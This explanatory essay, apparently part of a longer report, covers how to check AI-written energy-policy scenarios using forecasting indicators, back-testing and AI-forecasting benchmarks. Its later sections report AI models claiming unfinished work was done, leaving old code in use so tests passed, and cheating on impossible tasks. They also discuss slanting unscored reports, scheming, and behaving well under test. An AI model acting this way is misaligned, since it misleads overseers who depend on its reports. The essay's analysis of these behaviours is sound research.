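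The officials have to write these numbers down before any of the events resolve, because almost any story can be made to fit afterwards. Each time an indicator occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.3. If the officials start with even odds, the indicators are independent within each scenario and all three occur, the result is:

odds on A = 1 × (0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 are a probability of about 93%. If only two of the three indicators occur, the missing one multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, and the probability of A is 70%. But even if the country is heading for a shortage, there is a 22% chance that no more than one indicator will occur, which would leave the officials leaning towards cheap power.

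The indicators can also be used to score the adviser. An adviser who accepts these figures and starts from even odds should give the first indicator a 50% chance, the second 58% once the first has occurred, and the third 64% once both have. If all three occur, the Brier scores are 0.25, 0.18 and 0.13. Three forecasts are too few to measure anyone's skill well, but a department that commissioned thirty scenarios a year, with ten indicators each, would soon have hundreds.

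The 93% is more fragile than the adviser's score. Growing demand could make the country burn more gas, so the indicators may not be independent. If all three always occurred together, they would count as one, and A would reach only 70%. The estimates of 70% and 30% are also guesses. With 55% and 45% instead, the same three events would raise A to just 65%.

There may also be a scenario C that nobody wrote down, in which demand soars and the cable is late, but new wind farms prevent the shortage in the late 2030s. The three indicators would be as likely under C as under A. If the officials began by giving each scenario a one-third probability, they would end with 48% on A, 48% on C and 4% on B. They would have good reason to stop expecting cheap power, but not to expect a shortage.

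The indicators will also resolve long after the reactor manufacturer's deadline this month. They can still be useful if the contract lets the government cancel some of the reactors in 2029, and the minister could ask for that option before signing.

### Asking a crowd

RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have developed a similar procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. Planners agree on a topic and write scenarios in the usual way. They break each scenario down into driving forces and then into observable signals, turn the signals into questions that will have clear answers, and keep the most informative questions. A crowd of forecasters gives probabilities and reasons, which the planners feed back into the scenarios before briefing policymakers and starting again. A related RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*,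 also treats forecasting as an addition to scenario planning, not a replacement for it.

The method checks a scenario by tracking questions about near-term events. When a question resolves in a way that contradicts one of the scenario's main assumptions, the planners reconsider the scenario. This should catch some errors early, but it doesn't measure whether the revised scenarios are better guides to the distant future. RAND and Metaculus describe the approach as exploratory.

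The method also needs many forecasters. The programme behind it has ended. RAND's archive records 3,433 people who made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, or about 490 per question. Few departments could find that many forecasters for each AI-written draft.

### Which indicators are worth the trouble

The Forecasting Research Institute finds informative questions with a method it calls conditional trees. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used it to study whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

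They then asked eight superforecasters how likely the events were and how their estimates of extinction would change if each one did or didn't happen. From these answers the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much someone expects to learn from the answer. A very revealing event has a low value of information if it almost certainly won't happen. Suppose there is a 2% chance under A, and a 0.1% chance under B, that the neighbour bans electricity exports by 2028. A ban would raise the odds on A twentyfold. But if the two scenarios are equally likely to begin with, the answer is expected to remove only 0.8% of the uncertainty between them, measured in bits (the standard unit of information), compared with about 12% for each of the three indicators above.

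Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But the best of them, which asks whether AI systems in some country will, on a large scale, freeze people's assets or restrict their movement, voting, internet access, housing or jobs, was expected to remove only 3.55% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. If well-chosen indicators for the minister's scenario were equally weak, it would take dozens of them to get close to 93%.

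People also disagreed about which questions were informative. One question was whether human-level AI that passes tests of alignment (roughly, whether it does what people intend) will still not exist by 2070. Experts worried about AI expected the answer to remove 14.7% of their uncertainty, while the more sceptical superforecasters expected it to remove 0.4%. The value of information depends on a person's beliefs about how events are connected, and those beliefs may be wrong.

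McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they know of little evidence that long-range forecasts are accurate, or that people can reliably judge how likely one event is if another happens. Some of the forecasters at first committed the conjunction fallacy. The researchers can't start checking until 2030, when they could ask whether the forecasters changed their minds as much as they had predicted. That would show whether the forecasters updated consistently, but not whether they were right about 2100.

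### Scenarios and questions on demand

Forethought sketches an automated scenario tool, which it calls "scenario planning on tap", and regards validation as the hard part. It suggests testing the tool on past situations, checking its consistency, and comparing it with expert judgement or with forecasts of near-term events. It thinks none of these checks can fully show whether a scenario reflects how the world works or is just a coherent story. But it hopes that, over time, the track record of the parts that resolve could indicate how far to trust the rest.

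An automated tool would need a person or another system to write the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes them using AI agents. The agents started from 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of companies' revenue forecasts, searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each question was worth asking, unambiguous and possible to settle. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

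The researchers estimate that about 96% of these questions were sound, meaning nobody would have to cancel them, compared with about 92% on Metaculus, where people write most of the questions. AI agents also settled the questions afterwards, with about 95% accuracy in a sample that an expert checked by hand. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so settling all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours. Other expert forecasters, however, judged 16.8% of the questions trivial and 8.1% flawed.

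The system had more trouble settling questions about obscure things that did not happen. For example, an agent may conclude that nobody signed a new contract for the cable when it simply failed to find the announcement. Officials would have to check indicators like that themselves.

Bosse and colleagues also found some evidence that forecasting related questions first improves accuracy. For 500 of the questions, they had AI forecast three to five smaller questions before answering the main one, which lowered the Brier score on the main questions from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain could still be partly luck, and the AI researched the smaller questions two days later, when it may have had slightly fresher news. All of these questions resolved within about ten weeks. The researchers suggest extending the system to conditional questions, which scoring a scenario requires because each indicator must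 have a probability under each scenario.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI could also replace the crowd, because it now forecasts ordinary short-range questions about as well as the best people do. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten of its professional forecasters. The table gives the AI team's scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean the two teams were equally accurate.

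| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten human professionals scored higher than every AI system. A larger AI team that included all 274 systems did worse, scoring −12.1. In August, de Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, though de Neufville works with a company that builds such systems.

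Results are similar on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

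Some of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse on these questions than the price, and that none clearly beat it. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either, so this isn't evidence that AI forecasts worse than they do. But a forecaster could have looked excellent on these questions just by copying the price, and the minister has no market price to copy for a power shortage in 2041.

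The tournament questions are also much simpler than a scenario. Metaculus's typical example is how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers now need to find out how AI's success declines on less conventional questions, and he lists conditional questions first. An AI could therefore be very good at predicting whether the neighbour will sign the cable contract by June 2028 but much worse at predicting what the signature would imply about 2041.

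### Testing a forecaster on the past

Waiting even two years for indicators is slow, so researchers often back-test models on events that have already happened. They ask a model to forecast from a past date and score the forecast immediately. The test is fair only if the model has no information about what happened after that date. Forethought suggests using models whose training data stop at a past date to learn which ways of building scenarios work best.

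A little leaked knowledge can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a model's Brier score would be 0.20 without leakage, but the outcomes of one question in five have leaked and it answers those perfectly. Its score falls to 0.16, a 20% improvement that it could not repeat on questions about future events.

Developers usually state when a model's training data end, but *OracleProto* (2026) cites research showing that the effective cutoff can vary by subject. Asking the model may not reveal what it knows. In one example from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 answered that it didn't know a past outcome and then produced the correct figure. Some researchers have told models to ignore what they know about later events, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that this doesn't reproduce real ignorance.

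Letting a model search the web creates another leak, even if the researchers restrict it to pages from before the chosen date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found later information in 33% of the pages that Google returned under such a restriction and 35% of those from DuckDuckGo. Websites often update old pages without changing the date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a leak that is harder to spot, in which a restricted search returned an article about how the US Electoral College works. The article contained no later information, but it was relevant to the search only because of what happened on 6 January 2021.

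Questions can also give away the answer. If someone in 2026 writes a question for a back-test that starts in 2019, asking whether the neighbour will postpone its cable, a model may guess from the question itself that it did, because few people would ask about a cable that opened on time.

These leaks may already have misled people. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system that scored 0.093 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.095. The system did not repeat this result on a different set of questions, and leaked information is a plausible explanation, according to the review.

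Researchers are working on ways to correct for leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model's errors on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, adjusts for differences in difficulty, and estimates how much leakage improved the score. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the reasoning behind a forecast into claims, finds when each became known, and has the model make the forecast again without those that became known after the forecast date. The drop in accuracy indicates how much of the original performance came from hindsight.

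For a fifteen-year scenario ending today, a clean back-test would need a model with no training data from after 2011. Developers could train one, but it would be a different model from the one the minister uses, so the test would provide more evidence about the method of building scenarios than about the minister's model. And since all the test scenarios would cover 2011 to 2026, a method could do well just because it suited that period.

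### From months to decades

The main objection is that an adviser who is good at forecasting the next few months may be no good at forecasting 2041. McCaslin and colleagues note that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and the minister's scenario covers about 25 times as long. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few famous successes or failures, because a proper experiment takes at least a decade.

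One of the few studies with real data is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts of up to 25 years that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chances that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. Some forecasters across the two groups were subject specialists, and the rest were well-informed people from other fields.

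| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Others' average Brier score | Rise in score per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons. They also did better than a simple rule that used the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Expertise made no difference on borders, where errors grew two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

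Some of that growth occurs because more borders change over longer periods. Few change in 5 years, so always predicting "no change" scores well, but 9 of the 40 cases had changed after 25 years. A forecaster who knew only that frequency would score 0.17. The fitted trend puts the forecasters' average at about 0.155 after 25 years, so they still knew more than the frequency.

Accuracy declined more slowly in the subject where specialists were already ahead on shorter forecasts. This gives some support to using near-term indicators, since an adviser's early record may help in judging their later forecasts, at least in the same subject. But two subjects can't establish a general rule, and only three countries became nuclear powers in the whole period. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they chose easy questions from a calm period of history.

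In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No one used one in that time. But the two groups gave almost the same chance for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%. As in the 2022 forecasting tournament, knowing which group had been more accurate so far would not have helped anyone decide what to believe about the distant future.

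The specialists' lead also depended on there being no nuclear war. If one had happened before 2007, their average score for those forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. An adviser can build an excellent record over several quiet years by dismissing the event that a scenario warns about.

The minister should keep a separate record for each subject. Reactor schedules and grid construction change slowly and have many past cases, so an adviser who forecasts them well for two years may deserve some trust on ten-year forecasts. The neighbour's politics are more like the border questions, where even specialists had no advantage.

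### Choosing easy indicators

An adviser who knows that indicators will determine the score has a reason to choose ones that are easy to predict. A well-calibrated adviser expects a Brier score of 0.21 on events with a 70% chance and about 0.02 on events with a 98% chance, so choosing likelier events improves the expected score without any increase in skill.

It is easy to find questions with predictable answers. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, it almost never carries it out within three months. An adviser could therefore fill a list with deadlines that the neighbour's energy ministry is bound to miss. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

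The obvious remedy is to compare the adviser's score with a rival's on the same questions. Metaculus compares forecasters with one another, so nobody gains much from a question that everyone gets right. The officials could use the no-change rule as the rival, or have someone other than the adviser choose the indicators. Easy questions also tend to have a low value of information. If an event has a 98% chance under both scenarios, its occurrence doesn't change the odds between them.

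An adviser who wants the minister to believe in the shortage could still misuse such events. Suppose three events each have a 95% chance whichever scenario is right, but the adviser claims each has only a 50% chance under the cheap-power scenario. When all three occur, as they probably will, the odds on a shortage rise by a factor of (0.95/0.50)³, or about 6.9, which would raise its probability from 50% to 87%. The adviser's own forecasts will also look reasonably good. The officials could prevent this by letting someone who believes in the cheap-power scenario set its probabilities. That person would say 95%, and the three events would leave the probability of a shortage at 50%.

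## The dispute over relying on AI for strategy no one can check

Indicators can test the parts of a scenario that will become observable by 2028, but the minister still has to decide how far to trust an AI on the rest. AI safety researchers have argued about this at length because many of them expect to give AI a similar job. Clymer (2025) writes in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* that many AI companies mainly plan to have AI do the research that would make later AI safe. Part of that work is strategy, such as judging how dangerous a new system is and deciding whether to build it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a later stage, when people would leave nearly all such decisions to AI, perhaps in a rush.

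### Training that rewards apparent success

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped parts but reported that they had finished. In one case, the researcher told Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous jobs. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. When the researcher asked whether it had really made the change, the model said it hadn't.

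Redwood Research's best guess is that the models learned this from poor grading in training. Suppose an honest attempt at the hardest part of a task succeeds 60% of the time and fails visibly otherwise, while graders notice a skipped part 20% of the time. A model that tries gets full marks 60% of the time, and one that skips the part and writes a confident summary gets them 80% of the time. Training will favour skipping unless graders catch it more than 40% of the time. Graders of a scenario for 2041 might well miss a planning dispute that the model left out.

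This is one person's account, from unusually difficult work with models that Anthropic has since replaced, but developers' own tests found similar behaviour. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The RLHF experiments are further evidence of this behaviour, though critics dispute how much they show about ordinary training.

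Clymer describes another worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth. When people grade an AI's work on research they don't know how to do themselves, they will tend to reward answers that match their own opinions, so the AI will learn to repeat them. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, but the difference may be too small to prevent this. Clymer's example is a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would take off, which left many people confused about who was right. In the same way, officials who already favour reactors could train an AI to write excellent scenarios in favour of reactors.

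### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, assume the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people consistently misjudge in the same direction. People are good at recognising a bus in a photograph, even though that task has no precise standard either. Deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about more powerful models is much harder.

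They expect an AI's mistakes on such tasks to be harder to spot than a person's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the remaining mistakes will be strange. For instance, an AI testing another model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to that model that it is being tested. An AI can also produce far more work than people have time to review.

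Combining the results is another problem, even if each result is reasonable. Suppose a department commissions ten AI analyses of the reactor order. Each is certain to support the order if it is right and has a 50% chance of supporting it if it is wrong. If all ten support it and they are independent, the odds that the order is right rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share an assumption that would make them support the order regardless. The factor is then:

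1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 9.9

Another hundred analyses with the same possible flaw couldn't raise it above 10.

Scientists have recovered from many shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't rely on this kind of correction, because the first sign of a mistake could be a dangerous system already in use. The minister's risk is much smaller, but the country will order this fleet only once, so it can't count on correcting a mistake later either.

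### Using checkable research to improve the rest

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more hopeful case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some research has progress that can be measured with a single number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, interpreting results takes judgement, but experiments or formal proofs can settle many disputes. Conceptual research has neither kind of check, so people can only think and argue about it, without ever getting to see the answer. His examples include philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

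Carlsmith's conceptual category doesn't include every conceptual advance. He counts relativity as checkable because it made predictions that people could test. By the same standard, the minister's scenario is only partly checkable. An engineer can compare the reactor schedule with past projects, but the claim that two cold winters would change how parliament votes is closer to futurism.

He proposes automating the checkable research first, then using it to find better ways of checking the rest. Thousands of automated researchers could test which forms of debate help people reach correct answers, study how a model's behaviour changes when people can no longer check its work, or examine the model's internal workings. People could then judge an answer partly by the process that produced it, much as they might trust a textbook because they know how its authors work.

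This seems a good plan for improving methods of checking, because researchers can try those methods on questions whose answers they know. The final step is harder, because someone must decide whether a method that worked on those questions will also work on questions without known answers. Carlsmith accepts that this assessment is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of it themselves to get AI researchers that are as good as the best human ones. Bowkis and colleagues think hidden errors would do the most damage in such assessments.

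Clymer answers the "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection by proposing to grade how an AI reaches its conclusions. Graders would look at whether it responds sensibly to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions. They would ask, for example, how student loans affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers could then withhold everything published after 2020 from the AI and see whether it forecasts later events better than people do or rediscovers important research.

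In the discussion below the essay, one critic replied that people worry about work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. An AI could learn to write a paragraph about uncertainty without getting any better at dealing with it. The test against later events is the stronger part of Clymer's proposal, because graders' opinions can't change what happened.

### Ways to test a strategist

People who expect AI to become a good strategist point out that strategy can be partly checked. People can test an AI on predicting what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation, playing games such as *Civilization*, or making forecasts. They can also check its arguments for contradictions and factual errors, test the mathematical models it relies on, and ask for detailed reasons when it makes a surprising claim. Comparing its answers with those of larger models, or with its own answers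 after more computation, would show whether its advice is stable.

These tests measure different things. An AI that perfectly predicts experts' judgments will repeat their mistakes. A game has a clear winner, but its rules are fixed, unlike those of a neighbouring country's politics. Forecasting is probably the best of these tests because forecasts can be checked against real events.

Redwood Research suggests a version that would be harder to pass through practice alone. Developers would avoid training an AI on forecasting, then give it a lot of computing power and ask for its best forecasts. The AI would have to work out how to research the questions, perhaps by training a copy of itself, and how to combine the results. Redwood Research also suggests testing whether an AI can reproduce two organisations' unpublished conceptual research, which it could not have memorised. People would still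 have to judge how good that research was.

*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) proposes making AI better at strategy so that it can recognise when improving AI further would be too dangerous. The AI could then help persuade people to agree to a pause. The paper argues that strategy may be much easier to teach than philosophy, even though both offer little feedback from reality, because strategy has a clearer goal and an AI can build up from smaller strategic problems that are easier to train on.

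The author warns that the proposal could backfire if the AI's aims conflict with people's, since better strategy would help it take control. One commenter says many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate everyone else. Another worries that developers would train AI to underestimate the risks. People would also find advice to pause as hard to check as advice to continue, so the proposal faces the same problem it is meant to help with.

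### From proofs to strategy

Computer programs checked, line by line, some of the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026. If the skill behind those proofs carries over to strategy, people may be able to improve AI's strategic advice without grading it directly. Optimists can point to coding, where models have also become better at writing clear, maintainable programs, even though automatic tests measure those qualities poorly.

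Bowkis and colleagues would not be convinced by this sort of example. They note that models write well, but that people can recognise good writing, so developers can train models on reliable human judgements. Success at such tasks is weak evidence about how models perform on tasks where human judgements are wrong.

The evidence from business and forecasting is mixed. Leading models differed widely in how well they ranked crowdfunding projects, and GPT-6 Astra's success at predicting experimental results depended on the task. Some skill evidently carries over, but nobody can assume it will in a particular case. A proof starts from agreed axioms, whereas a strategist has to choose the premises, so even a flawless argument will mislead the minister if it wrongly assumes that reactors take five years to build.

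Experiments could measure this better. Redwood Research proposes training models with deliberately weakened grading and testing them with stronger grading. For example, one model could learn from graders who had ten minutes per answer and another from graders who had a day. If experts later found the two about equally good, grading quality would seem to matter less than pessimists fear. If the first model had learned to exploit hurried graders, people should expect something similar on questions where even a day isn't enough to judge an answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on completed research projects that are too recent for them to have learned about, since the researchers would already know the results.

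### What customers will pay to fix

Carlsmith finds some comfort in companies' strong financial reasons to fix these faults, since an AI that flatters people or cheats on tests is also worse at coding and developing medicines. But he worries that the improvements needed for science in general may come too late to help make the most powerful systems safe.

Redwood Research partly agrees. In April 2026, it estimated a 70% chance that the behaviour it described would be greatly reduced on similar tasks within a year, and a 45% chance that the behaviour would be almost completely gone. But it thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree and reviewing an answer can take nearly as long as producing it.

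Customers complain about failures they notice. A company will hear within days if its AI breaks a program, but it may never learn that its AI made a wrong forecast about the winter of 2035. Redwood Research points out that whether fixing the noticeable failures also improves strategic advice depends on how developers fix them. Better grading of coding tasks might do little for strategy, while a method that made models more careful in general could help with both.

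It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to. That rate was similar to earlier models', even though Anthropic was presumably trying to reduce it. Later models may do better. The optimists would have strong evidence if models improved on strategic tasks that developers had not trained them to do, and if outcomes, not just people's ratings, confirmed the improvement.

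### When the outcome comes late

Carlsmith notes that training AI on whether business strategies eventually make or lose money would take a long time and provide few examples. One of Clymer's critics similarly argues that progress in AI has depended heavily on frequent feedback and that models still learn slowly from long tasks without it.

Faster AI solves only part of this problem. At 50 times human speed, a one-month test could cover about four years of human work, so developers could see whether an AI stays sensible throughout a long research project. But they would still have to wait until the winter of 2035 to check a scenario set then. Back-tests on past events avoid the wait, if researchers can keep information about the outcomes from leaking to the AI.

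Checking against later outcomes is probably enough to expose large, repeated mistakes on subjects with many past cases, but not mistakes about one country's decision on one neighbour. This would change if researchers found that accuracy over two years reliably predicted accuracy over ten. The forecasts about nuclear powers and borders offer only a little evidence that it does.

### Were human strategists any better checked?

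Governments have always taken advice that nobody could verify. Managers at NASA and in the crowdfunding study made poor predictions, and prominent human strategists can decline to be tested. Redwood Research argues that disagreement among experts is not a special reason to avoid relying on AI, since a plan that relied on human researchers would have the same problem.

An AI is easier to test than a person in some ways. Officials can ask it the same question fifty times, reverse the options or withhold a fact, and it won't remember the earlier attempts. Researchers can also estimate what a particular way of reasoning would have predicted in the past. They can rarely do this for people, because few people recorded their forecasts.

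Although human strategists were poorly checked for accuracy, their motives and typical mistakes were more familiar than an AI's. Carlsmith says a researcher often has good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and that such evidence is harder to get about an AI. Human advisers also differ from one another more than copies of one model do. The best comparison would give human and AI advisers the same strategic questions, with outcomes that neither knew, and hide from the graders who wrote each answer. The crowdfunding study came close to this, though for decisions much simpler than the minister's.

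### Unskilled advice and slanted advice

An adviser who doesn't know how long reactors take to build needs different checks from one who knows but leaves it out. Unskilled advice tends to go wrong whether or not anyone is checking. If 10% of an adviser's reports contain a serious mistake, an official who thoroughly examines 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one such mistake (1 − 0.9²⁰).

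Slanted advice can be so rare that spot checks will probably miss it. Suppose an AI writes 200 reports and slants only the one on the reactors. An official who examines 20 at random has a 10% chance of picking that report, and might still miss the slant. An AI that could tell which reports people could check would slant only the others, and could still have an excellent record on resolved forecasts.

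A model can be slanted without having a hidden plan, for example if it recommends the long-term option whatever the facts are. Redwood Research thinks the models it described had learned to make their work look successful, and doubts that they were deliberately sabotaging it. When the researcher asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions or noticed any flaws, it usually reported the problems at once. Officials should therefore ask what a scenario leaves out before they discuss its conclusions.

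A separate AI reviewer also helps, but Redwood Research found that the reviewer sometimes overrated the work because of the first model's write-up. Reviewers did better when the researcher told them what kind of cheating to look for. Tailored instructions and extra checks solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

Scheming, in which an AI pursues a hidden goal, is much harder to detect. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that the models of the time were probably not scheming. Redwood Research mostly sets scheming aside in its proposed tests of strategic ability, because an AI that recognized it was being tested could behave well until people relied on it.

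| Check | Unskilled advice | Slanted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Record on resolved forecasts | Good for similar questions | Weak if the AI slants only what nobody will score |
| Engineer or original documents | Good for facts and schedules | Finds false claims, but may miss omissions |
| Changing the facts or the order of options | Finds advice that ignores the case | Finds a fixed preference, but perhaps not a hidden goal |
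| Second AI as reviewer | Finds mistakes the two don't share | Weaker if the first persuades it or both have the same slant |
| Staged chances to cheat | Little help | Finds simple cheating, unless the AI recognises the test |
| Examining the model's internal workings | May show how it reached an answer | Could reveal a hidden goal, but methods are still imperfect |

Carlsmith suggests that if people can't rule out that an AI is scheming, they should limit it to work they can check thoroughly without trusting it, at least until they have better evidence about its aims. He thinks even this is dangerous with the most capable systems. The minister could apply this rule by having the AI collect the construction times of past reactors, each with a source an official can open, and leaving the recommendation to people.
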